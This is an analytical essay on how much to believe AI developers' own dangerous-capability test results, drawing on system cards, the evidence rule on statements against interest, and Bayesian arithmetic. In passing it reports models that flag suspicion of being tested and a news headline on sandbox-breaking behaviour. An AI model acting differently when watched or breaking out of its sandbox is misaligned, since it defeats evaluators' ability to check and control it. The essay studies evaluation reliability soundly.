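# How far to believe AI developers' alarming and reassuring results from tests of their own models

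## What do AI developers test for, and what counts as an alarming or a reassuring result?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, both for usefulness and for potential harm. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run many of these tests and publish the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, the tests cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (roughly, how far a model could take over the work of building its successors).

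The company that sells a model also does most of the testing, so the public mostly learns how dangerous the model is from the company that makes it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and also engaged outside testers.

### What a test looks like

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn publicly known security flaws into exploits, meaning working attacks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra, then the company's unreleased flagship, scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the solutions in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did far better than the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it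 also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

Scores of this kind can rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise (a sort of practice break-in) in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

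Biology is slower and messier to test, because testers have to measure how much the model improves what a person can do, which they call "uplift". In a test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and Anthropic counted the result as notable only if the protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 of them. The 12 people who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the 10 who worked with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The groups were too small to measure the gap precisely, but the newer model seems to have helped more, though its users still averaged well above the 1.8 threshold.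 The test also covered only writing a protocol, and Anthropic stressed that carrying one out is hard even for experts.

Developers publish these numbers in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and describes their tests and results. Cards are long, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. About 45 of those pages cover weapons, automated AI research and cybersecurity. The rest cover how the model responds to harmful requests, how it behaves when acting on its own as an agent, whether its conduct matches its developer's intentions, whether it might have a welfare of its own, and how well it does ordinary work such as coding.

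A test score is hard to interpret without a limit to compare it with. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires added safeguards or restrictions. Crossing one can delay a model's release or limit which customers get it. The four thresholds that recur are High and Critical, described below based on OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and CB-1 and CB-2, described based on Anthropic's cards.

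| Threshold | Developer | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon |
| CB-2 | Anthropic | Do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons |
| High | OpenAI | Widen existing routes to severe harm |
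| Critical | OpenAI | Open routes to severe harm that did not exist before |

OpenAI defines its Critical level more precisely for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

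### The score, the reading and the decision

Any published result has three layers: the raw score, the developer's interpretation of it (usually a judgement on whether the model has crossed a threshold), and the developer's decision, which may be to release, delay, restrict or add safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI judged from this and expert findings that the model met the Critical threshold. It decided to delay parts of the model's development and release, and to open its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and its *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release on 3 September, two days after the company announced the Critical finding.

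The developer's interest can enter at every layer. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort made in a test to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. A model with good tools and careful prompts scores higher than the same model without them, and the developer picks the tools and the prompts. The Mythos Preview card contains a striking example, from AI research rather than weapons. One task is to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 190-fold with the standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental set-up. The same model lands on either side of the line. Anthropic printed both figures, but a developer that wanted a low number could have run only the standard version. (In its automated biology tests Anthropic leans the other way, and reports the highest score from several versions of the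 model, including one without safeguards.)

Developers have more discretion in interpreting the results. Mythos Preview fell well short in the protocol trial, but it scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. On virology questions with images it scored 0.574, against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic concluded that it was "hard to be confident" about CB-1, and that the model had not passed CB-2. Another company could have reported the same figures accurately and drawn different conclusions. Anthropic conceded that its judgements rely increasingly on subjective assessment, because the model now reaches the ceiling of many objectively scored tests.

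The September card includes a smaller case. In a test of simulated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored inside the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are fair, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that reading.

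The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model, from November 2026, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have crossed it. The post objected more sharply on automated AI research. METR, an outside group that tests models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is based on a doubling, and the company judged that the model had not crossed it. METR's estimate was for a different, internal model, but thezvi considers that model reasonably close in ability to the released one.

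A developer can also change the threshold that counts as alarming. In April, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more harmful than past catastrophes. By September it covered only a model that could replace scarce experts. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new wording strictly harder to meet, and noted that Anthropic's policy described the change as a revision while the system card described it as a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, openly lists it as an updated threshold. In the company's favour, it had already warned in the April system card that it would probably rewrite the threshold, because many existing models gave "significant help" in the trivial sense of making people more productive.

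Developers' release decisions need not follow from their test results. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and noted that its policy had not required this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) instead describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is offered to everyone, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and Mythos to approved organisations, with looser ones. How strict to make the safeguards is partly a commercial choice, since blocked requests can annoy customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than in the previous Fable, and that the company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

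### Alarming and reassuring results

An alarming result is a developer's report that its model has, or may have, a dangerous capability or tendency. One example is OpenAI's announcement on 1 September that Astra met Critical.

A reassuring result is a developer's report that its model lacks an alarming capability or tendency, or falls short of a threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models did not reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The two strongest models could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

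A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over a threshold only because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The finding that Astra had reached the threshold came 25 days later. A precautionary designation is still an alarming result, because the developer is telling the public that the model may have the capability, but it is a much weaker claim than a finding.

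The verbs in these documents matter for that reason. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" the models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it wrote that it had "determined" that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model that OpenAI had released to outside users. Anthropic judged in early September that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it treats Opus 5.5 as having them, although the two models had differed only modestly in its tests. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic chose a different verb because its judgment had changed.

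Developers often report alarming and reassuring results together. The Opus 5.5 card places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, and Anthropic adds that it sees no indication the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Credence is the degree of belief a reader gives a claim, expressed as a probability. A reader whose credence is 0.2 that a new model meets the Critical threshold thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it does. The developer's report should usually change that credence, but people disagree about whether bad news should change it more than good news does.

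The simplest argument for believing a developer's alarming results more readily than its reassuring ones is that the developer has a motive to hide danger but no motive to invent it. A finding of danger seems to hurt the developer, while a finding of safety helps it. Courts reason in a similar way when they trust a statement because it went against the interests of the person who made it.

The argument treats two separate questions as one: whether the developer sincerely reports what it believes its tests showed, and whether the test correctly shows if the model has the capability. Motive affects sincerity directly but accuracy only indirectly, since a company that hopes for a low score may not search very hard for a high one. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of safety research priorities that more than 100 conference participants discussed, defines validity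 as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A test can fail by that standard even when the company running it is honest.

A developer can honestly overstate or understate a danger. If OpenAI had used only the public version of ExploitBench, Astra's 100% might have reflected memory rather than skill, and the company would have announced in good faith a danger it had not demonstrated. A developer can also sincerely report a reassuring result that is wrong, for instance if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mention a suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which in Anthropic's view makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi quotes a similar observation from OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer's own mistakes can also make a result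 too reassuring. Anthropic disclosed in April that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

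## What does the law require before it trusts a statement made against interest?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered as evidence that its content is true. US federal courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because the speaker was not under oath and the other side cannot cross-examine them.

Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception to the rule against hearsay for a statement against interest, one so harmful to the speaker when made that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it true. The argument for believing AI developers' bad news rests on the same intuition, and judges have spent a long time working out its limits.

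### What Rule 804(b)(3) requires

The official text of the rule, published by the U.S. House of Representatives and last changed in December 2024, requires a statement "so contrary to the declarant's proprietary or pecuniary interest" that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The declarant is the person who made the statement. A statement also qualifies if it had an equally strong tendency to expose the declarant to civil or criminal liability, or to ruin the declarant's own legal claim against someone else. The statement must have been against the declarant's interest when it was made, so a remark that seemed harmless then does not count even if it later proved damaging.

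The United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) contains the hearsay rules and notes from the Advisory Committee that drafted them. The committee justified the exception for statements against interest on the grounds that people do not make statements "damaging to themselves unless satisfied for good reason that they are true". It called this an assumption and cited a court case for it, not evidence about how people behave.

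The assumption addresses some of the dangers of hearsay better than others. An absent speaker might be lying, might have misperceived the events or might misremember them, and the listener might have misunderstood. The prospect of harm discourages lying. It may also make people check their facts before they speak, but they can still make honest mistakes that hurt them, and the rule requires only that the speaker would have believed the statement.

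The law also limits which kinds of harm count. The older common law accepted only harm to money or property. It excluded exposure to criminal punishment, apparently because judges suspected that defendants would invent confessions by people who could no longer be questioned. The Advisory Committee thought this was illogical and added criminal liability. It also wanted to include statements that would expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", since it considered that motive as strong as a financial one. Congress removed those words because the House committee thought such statements lacked sufficient guarantees of reliability. An alarming test result harms an AI developer partly by damaging its reputation, but under the federal rule that would not be enough. The statement would also have to threaten the company's money or legal position.

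The declarant must be unavailable as well. They may be dead or too ill to testify, may claim a legal privilege, may refuse to answer despite a court order, may not remember, or may be beyond the reach of the party that wants their evidence. That party cannot rely on the rule if it caused the absence in order to keep the declarant from testifying. The Advisory Committee explained the requirement as a ranking: live testimony is best, good hearsay comes next, and losing the evidence altogether is worst. Courts therefore use the exception when they cannot get something better. (Not everyone thought this necessary. A Senate committee remarked in the 1970s that there was a good case for dropping the requirement for statements against interest.)

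When a party in a criminal case offers a statement because it exposes the declarant to criminal liability, the rule also requires corroborating circumstances that "clearly indicate its trustworthiness". Originally, this requirement applied only to statements that would help clear the accused. A 2010 amendment extended it to statements that prosecutors use, but not to civil cases.

Since the 2024 amendment, judges applying the corroboration test must consider both the circumstances in which the declarant spoke, such as timing, spontaneity and likely motive, and any independent evidence, according to the committee's note to *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* in the Federal Rules of Evidence. Some courts had previously refused to consider independent evidence. If a third party has confessed to a crime, for instance, judges must consider evidence that supports the confession,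 such as evidence that the person was near the scene, as well as evidence that contradicts it. Utah Courts took public comments until April 2026 on a similar proposed change to the state's rule.

### Why "admission against interest" is a confusion

People often call a damaging statement an "admission against interest". The phrase mixes up Rule 804(b)(3) with Rule 801(d)(2), a separate provision that covers statements by an opposing party. Under the second rule, someone suing a company can use the company's own past statements against it without showing that the company is unavailable or that the statements hurt it when they were made.

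The reasons for the two rules differ too. Courts admit a party's own statement because, under the adversary system, people have to answer for what they have said. The treatise section *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* adds that a party can hardly complain about having had no chance to cross-examine itself. The Advisory Committee wrote that "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required", and it did not require the party to have first-hand knowledge of the facts.

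The committee dropped the word "admissions" from the rule's heading in 2011. It explained in the United States Code that the word was confusing, because the provision can cover a statement even if the party "admitted" nothing and the statement was not against its interest when made. In 2024 the committee extended the provision to those who take over a party's legal position, such as the estate of someone who has died. It argued in a note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* that a successor should not be in a better position than the person it succeeds. This argument is about fairness and has no bearing on whether the statement is likely to be true.

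Suppose an AI developer boasts in May that its engineers have tested a new model's hacking skills more thoroughly than any rival would. The model later causes damage, and a victim sues. The court would admit the boast even though it flattered the company when it was published, and the victim could use it to prove that the company had done the tests by May and so had reason to know what the model could do.

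An alarming result in a system card would enter a lawsuit against the developer by the same route, without any inquiry into what it had cost. The fact that courts admit such statements is therefore no evidence that they are reliable. Anyone who wants legal support for believing bad news from a developer has to look to Rule 804(b)(3) and accept its conditions. (An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April, with effect from 1 December, changes a different part of Rule 801 and leaves both provisions as they are.)

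### Harris and the cocaine

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) is the leading case on how much of a self-incriminating account to trust. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on the highway, searched his rental car with his consent, and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases in the trunk.

Drug Enforcement Administration agent Donald Walton interviewed Harris by telephone soon afterwards. Harris told him that he got the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that he was supposed to leave it in a particular dumpster that night. Harris repeated the story in person a few hours later. There was also physical evidence against Williamson. The luggage bore his sister's initials, the rental agreement listed him as an additional driver, and the glove compartment held an envelope addressed to him.

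Walton began to arrange for the delivery to go ahead under police control. Harris then said he could not let Walton do it, and admitted that he had made up the dumpster and lied about the Cuban. He now said he was driving the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who had been travelling ahead of him in another rental car. According to Harris, Williamson had turned round after the stop, driven past and seen the open trunk, so a staged delivery could not work. Harris said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson. He did not want Walton to record the interview, and he refused to sign a written version.

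Harris then refused to testify at Williamson's trial, although the prosecution gave him immunity and the judge eventually held him in contempt. The judge allowed Walton to repeat what Harris had told him, on the theory that Harris had incriminated himself. The jury convicted Williamson, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to set aside the appeal court's judgment, but they disagreed about how much of Harris's account a jury could properly have heard.

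Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for six justices in this part of her opinion, held that judges must consider each remark in an account separately and admit only those that are self-incriminating. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," she wrote. She added that a truth is especially persuasive when it incriminates the speaker. In Harris's dumpster story, for example, the parts that turned out to be false were the ones that did not incriminate him.

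A judge still has to read each remark in context. O'Connor pointed out that "Sam and I went to Joe's house" sounds harmless by itself but can be damaging if it links the speaker to Sam and Joe's conspiracy. Justice Antonin Scalia imagined a man who says he lawfully bought a gun, parked outside a bank with the keys in the ignition and the driver's door ajar, then went in and robbed it. Buying the gun and parking the car were not crimes, but any reasonable person would see that mentioning them alongside the robbery was damaging.

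O'Connor thought that some of what Harris said would be admissible. When he told Walton that he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase, he gave up his only real defence, ignorance. Naming Williamson added very little to his own criminal liability, though, and might have helped him, since small participants in a drug conspiracy often get shorter sentences than its leaders, especially if they help the authorities catch them. She sent the case back so that the appeal court could review the remarks.

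Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three colleagues, accepted O'Connor's rule but applied it more strictly, concluding that nothing Harris said qualified. The police had caught him with enough cocaine for a minimum of 12 years in prison, and denying that he knew about it would probably not have saved him. His admissions therefore added little to his legal risk, and he used them to present himself as a minor figure working for somebody else. Ginsburg reasoned that how much a confession harms the speaker depends on what he would have faced without it, so he risks little by admitting what is about to be discovered anyway.

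Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by two colleagues, wanted a looser rule. If a speaker made a truly damaging remark, Kennedy would have admitted related statements too, with two exceptions. A court should exclude a related statement that is so self-serving as to be unreliable, and it should exclude the whole account if the speaker probably had a significant motive to win favourable treatment. A court could therefore admit all of "John and I robbed the bank", because naming John is usually neutral, but might exclude "John, not I, shot the teller". Kennedy also objected that O'Connor's rule could hurt innocent defendants. If a stranger confessed "I robbed the store alone", an innocent defendant could use only "I robbed the store", because the rule would exclude "alone", the word that cleared him.

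The dispute was about collateral statements, which do not harm the speaker but belong to a longer account that does. System cards contain many of them. O'Connor wrote that a self-incriminating remark shows "nothing at all" about the reliability of a collateral statement beside it. That seems too strong as a claim about probability, because a person who admits a damaging truth in one sentence has given at least a little evidence of being truthful in the next. The evidence is weakest when the next sentence is something a liar would also want to say, and both O'Connor and Kennedy were most suspicious of such statements.

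### Statements made in custody

The U.S. Supreme Court considered another accomplice's confession in *Lilly v. Virginia* (1999). In December 1995, Benjamin Lilly, his brother Mark and Mark's roommate Gary Barker spent two days committing burglaries and robberies. They abducted Alex DeFilippis, and one of them shot and killed him.

Police questioned Mark twice between 1:35 and 2:53 a.m. They told him he would face an armed robbery charge, and that unless he broke "family ties" Benjamin might drag him into a life sentence. Mark admitted to stealing some liquor and a 12-pack of beer, and to being there when the worse crimes happened. He said Benjamin had shot DeFilippis. Mark later declined to testify at Benjamin's trial, so the prosecution introduced the tapes of his questioning. The jury convicted Benjamin of murder, and the court sentenced him to death.

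All nine justices agreed to reverse the Virginia court's decision. In a part of his opinion that only three others joined, Justice John Paul Stevens called confessions that incriminate an accomplice inherently unreliable. He reasoned that Mark's exposure to some criminal liability did not support what he said about his brother, Benjamin. The police had read Mark his rights, but a voluntary statement can still be an attempt to shift blame. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and two colleagues thought Stevens had gone too far. They noted that Mark's admissions about himself were separate from his accusation against Benjamin, and they left open whether courts could admit accomplice confessions made to friends, relatives or fellow prisoners.

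*Lilly* concerned a defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, and the Court adopted a different test for that right in 2004. The point about motive still holds, and the Advisory Committee had made it decades earlier. It observed that a confession in custody may be an attempt to win favour with the authorities, while the same words spoken to an acquaintance would easily qualify as a statement against interest. How far a statement goes against the speaker's interest therefore depends partly on who is listening and what they can offer in return.

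*Lilly* and the current evidence rule treat supporting evidence differently. Stevens considered it irrelevant that other evidence backed up parts of Mark's story, because he wanted to know whether the confession was trustworthy in its own right. Since 2024, judges who apply Rule 804(b)(3) in criminal cases have had to take such evidence into account. The newer approach is better for a reader who wants to know what happened.

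### People do confess falsely

The main objection to trusting statements against interest is that people sometimes confess to serious crimes they did not commit. Roughly one in eight cases in the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of wrongful convictions in the United States since 1989, involves a false confession. Among people cleared by DNA evidence, the share is more than a quarter. A statement can therefore be false even when it exposes the speaker to decades in prison. These figures don't measure what share of all confessions are false, because the database includes only people who were exonerated.

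Pressure is the usual explanation for false confessions. Interrogations can last for hours, and police may threaten a heavier sentence, hint at leniency or claim to have evidence that does not exist. Young people and people with intellectual disabilities are especially vulnerable. A suspect may see confessing as the fastest way to end the interview and hope to avoid the more distant threat of prison by explaining things later. Some suspects confess to protect someone else, and a few become so confused that they believe they committed the crime.

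Most of these cases are consistent with the idea that people avoid harming themselves, because the suspect thought at that moment that confessing was the better option. An outsider who considers only the prison sentence misjudges what the suspect wanted. But outsiders often can't see the pressures on a suspect, and a confession made under them reads much like any other, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the rule. Kennedy noted in *Williamson* that courts have excluded confessions made after an explicit promise of dropped charges or a shorter sentence, but have often accepted them where the police promised nothing and warned the suspect of his rights.

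An AI company doesn't face the pressure of a police interrogation, but outsiders can misjudge its interests just as they can misjudge a suspect's. A statement that obviously hurts the company may also benefit it in ways that are harder to see.

### Conditions to carry over

The rule and the cases suggest five conditions an alarming result should meet before a reader trusts it more because it hurts the developer.

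1. The developer foresaw the harm when it spoke. If a company publishes a test score that it considers routine, and customers then panic, the panic is no evidence of the company's sincerity.

2. The harm was large enough. The rule's phrase is "so contrary", and a small embarrassment would not stop a company from publishing something it doubted. Ginsburg's point applies here as well: the harm to count is the extra harm that came from speaking, compared with what would have happened if the company had kept quiet.

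3. No gain offset the harm. What matters is the net interest, meaning what the developer gains from making a statement minus what the statement costs it. Harris exposed himself to prison and may still have come out ahead.

4. Each statement stands or falls alone. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its Critical threshold may have been against its interest, but its assurance that the safeguards were good enough was not.

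5. Something else supports the statement. An outside tester might get a similar result, or the company might take a costly step that makes sense only if it believes its own finding. Evidence that points the other way counts too, as it has for judges since 2024.

A reader will rarely be able to confirm all five. The offsetting gain is probably the hardest to check, because the public doesn't know the developer's plans.

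### Where the analogy strains

Harris knew what was in the suitcase, decided what to tell Walton, and would have served the sentence himself. In a company, these roles fall to different people. Researchers run the test, managers decide what to publish, and shareholders bear much of the loss if customers leave. A researcher who writes up an alarming result may lose nothing by it and could even gain some professional standing. But if executives with a great deal to lose had to approve the finding, it has passed a kind of scrutiny that Harris's story never faced.

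The law treats a company as a single speaker for some purposes. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an employee's statement about a matter within their job can be used as evidence against the employer. This makes the employer responsible for the words but doesn't identify whose interests shaped them. The Advisory Committee noted that courts had once tended to exclude such statements, "since few principals employ agents for the purpose of making damaging statements". AI developers are an exception, because they pay people to look for dangers in their products and write down what they find.

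The declarant in a Rule 804(b)(3) case is also unavailable to testify, which is why the court settles for hearsay. But regulators, journalists and outside testers can still ask an AI developer how it ran a test and what it left out, though it may refuse to answer. A reader should be less willing to accept a bare statement when the company could easily supply the details.

Another difference is that Harris knew firsthand what he was carrying, while a developer has to infer what its model can do from a limited set of tests. Those tests can mislead even a sincere company.

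The largest difference is that Rule 804(b)(3) governs whether a jury may hear a statement at all (admissibility), not how far the jury should believe it (weight). The judge's ruling doesn't settle whether the statement is true. If the statement is admitted, the U.S. House of Representatives text of Rule 806 allows the other side to attack the absent speaker's credibility much as if the speaker had testified. The judge must either admit or exclude each statement, and excludes some partly to be fair to a defendant who cannot question the person accusing him.

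Someone reading a system card has no jury to protect and no reason to exclude any evidence. They can give partial credence to both reassuring results, which serve the developer, and alarming ones, which hurt it. For this reader, the five conditions are matters of degree. An alarming result that meets three of them deserves more belief than one that meets none, but the legal rule doesn't indicate how much more.

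## How much further should an alarming result move a reader than a reassuring one?

The legal rule doesn't specify how far a reader should move, but the reader can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability for revising a belief when evidence comes in. The reader estimates how probable the developer's report would be if the model were dangerous, and how probable it would be if the model were not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the reader's earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A report that is 14 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is not changes those odds to 14 to 4, a credence of 78%.

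### Starting with an honest developer

Suppose that before the developer publishes anything, a reader sees a 20% chance that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer's test flags a dangerous model with probability s = 0.7 and a harmless one with probability f = 0.05. It misses the other 30% of dangerous models, perhaps because the testers did not draw out the models' full abilities.

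If 200 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the test flags 140 of them, along with 40 of the 800 harmless ones. An honest developer reports exactly what the test found, so it issues 180 alarms, of which 140 (78%) are right. It also issues 820 reassurances, of which 60 (7%) are about dangerous models.

An alarm therefore raises this reader's estimated probability of danger by 58 percentage points, while a reassurance lowers it by only 13, even though nobody has hidden or invented anything. Part of the gap comes from the test, which seldom raises a false alarm but often misses real danger. An alarm is 14 times as probable with a dangerous model as with a harmless one (0.7 divided by 0.05), whereas a reassurance is only about 3.2 times as probable with a harmless model as with a dangerous one (0.95 divided by 0.3).

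The rest comes from the starting point, because a credence of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. Someone who began at 80% would go up to 98% after an alarming result and down to 56% after a reassuring one, so the reassuring result would move them further. The likelihood ratios would still be 14 and 3.2, which makes them a better measure of how strong a report is, since they don't depend on what the reader believed beforehand.

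### Adding the developer's motive

A developer can depart from its test result in two directions. The concealment rate, c, is the probability that a developer whose test found danger reports safety. The overstatement rate, o, is the probability that a developer whose test found no danger reports danger. Combining these with the test's own errors gives the probability of an alarm:

P(alarm | danger) = s(1 − c) + (1 − s)o

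P(alarm | no danger) = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)o

The vertical bar means "if", so the first line gives the probability of an alarm if the model is dangerous. Either the test detects the danger and the developer reports it, which has probability s(1 − c), or the test misses the danger and the developer announces it anyway, which has probability (1 − s)o. In the second case the developer is right by luck. The second line gives the probability of an alarm if the model is harmless. Here f(1 − c) is the probability that the test gives a false alarm and the developer reports it in good faith, and (1 − f)o is the probability that the test is clean and the developer presents it as alarming. Subtracting each line from 1 gives the probability of a reassurance.

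With s, f and the starting credence of 20% held fixed, five kinds of conduct give these results:

| Developer's conduct | Credence in danger after an alarm | Credence in danger after a reassurance | Likelihood ratio of an alarm, for danger | Likelihood ratio of a reassurance, for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (c = 0, o = 0) | 78% | 7% | 14 | 3.2 |
| Conceals half (c = 0.5, o = 0) | 78% | 14% | 14 | 1.5 |
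| Overstates a fifth (c = 0, o = 0.2) | 44% | 7% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Does both (c = 0.5, o = 0.2) | 32% | 16% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Conceals half, overstates a little (c = 0.5, o = 0.05) | 56% | 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |

### Concealment weakens only the good news

When people say that bad news is more believable, most have in mind a developer that conceals half its findings and never overstates. This developer's alarms are as strong evidence as an honest developer's, because the factor (1 − c) appears in both formulas and cancels when the reader divides one by the other. Out of the 1,000 models, it announces 70 real dangers and 20 false alarms, the same proportion as the honest developer's 140 and 40. It issues reassurances in place of the 90 findings it conceals. Since 70 of those findings concern dangerous models, 130 of its 910 reassurances are wrong, and a reader who hears one should lower their estimate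 of the chance that the model is dangerous only to 14%.

A developer that loses money by announcing danger is unlikely to invent an alarm, so o stays close to zero, and the reader can treat the alarm as if it came from an honest source. The motive to hide danger doesn't make the alarm more believable than an honest source's would be.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) illustrates the same pattern with an imagined head of state who wants a firm to invest. The leader asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. With probability 2/3 the bank reports the truth. Otherwise the leader dictates the report, which is then always good news. The firm can believe bad news completely, because the leader would never dictate it. Good news raises the firm's credence that the economy is good only from 1/2 to 3/4.

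Distrust turns out to help the firm. If the bank were fully independent, the leader would commission a deliberately blurry report, and the firm would expect to earn no more with it than without it. Because the firm has doubts about the bank, the leader does best to commission a fully revealing report, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. By analogy, a developer with sceptical readers may have to choose tests that could embarrass it. (The analogy needs the developer to announce its tests in advance and stick to them, as the leader does in the model.)

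Reassurances can lose value in this way even if nobody lies. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2019) describes sources that tell the truth when they know it and otherwise give the answer they prefer. A developer that reads every inconclusive test as a sign of safety does the same.

### A little overstatement does a lot of damage

Overstatement has the opposite effect, weakening alarms but not reassurances. If a developer never conceals an alarming result but reports danger after one clean test in five, it issues a fifth fewer reassurances for dangerous and harmless models alike, so each reassurance is as informative as before. But the 820 clean tests now produce 164 extra alarms, 152 of them about harmless models, and credence in danger after an alarm falls from 78% to 44%. At this rate of overstatement, an alarm and a reassurance have the same likelihood ratio, so readers no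 longer have reason to give the alarm more weight.

Much smaller rates of overstatement matter too, because most tests find nothing, and each of those is a chance to overstate. In the last row of the table, the developer overstates after 5% of its 820 clean tests. This produces only 41 alarms, but 38 of them are about harmless models. The developer also conceals half its real findings, so it announces only 90 of them. Of the resulting 131 alarms, 73 (56%) are right. Concealment alone would not make alarms less credible, but here it removes genuine alarms and leaves the overstated ones. Without concealment, the same 5% rate of overstatement would leave credence at 65%.

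A reader has to guess the overstatement rate, and for a single report they can average over the possibilities. Someone who sees a three-quarters chance that a developer never overstates, and a one-quarter chance that it does so one time in five, should use a rate of 0.05. So even if a developer is probably honest, readers may have reason to believe its alarming results much less when they can see a plausible gain in raising alarm, such as publicity.

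An alarm is still some evidence of danger as long as the developer is more likely to announce danger after finding it than after finding nothing, that is, as long as c and o add up to less than 1. If a developer announced danger whatever its tests found, an alarm would leave the reader at 20%, where they started, and give them no reason to go lower. People who say "they're only hyping their product, so it must be harmless" are mistakenly treating the alarm as evidence of safety.

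The formulas also assume that the developer conceals real findings and false alarms at the same rate. This is reasonable if the developer can't tell them apart, but it might be able to. Suppose executives order a retest after an alarming score, and as a result drop 80% of the false alarms and half of the real findings. Credence after an alarm then rises to 90%, above the 78% for an honest developer. But if real dangers are more damaging to announce, the developer might conceal 80% of the real findings and only half of the false alarms, and credence then falls to 58%. Which case is more realistic depends on what happens inside the company between the test and the announcement.

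### The same arithmetic in medical research

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this kind of calculation famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He defined a bias term, u, as the share of analyses that should have produced no finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. In his formulas, u enters exactly as o does in the ones above.

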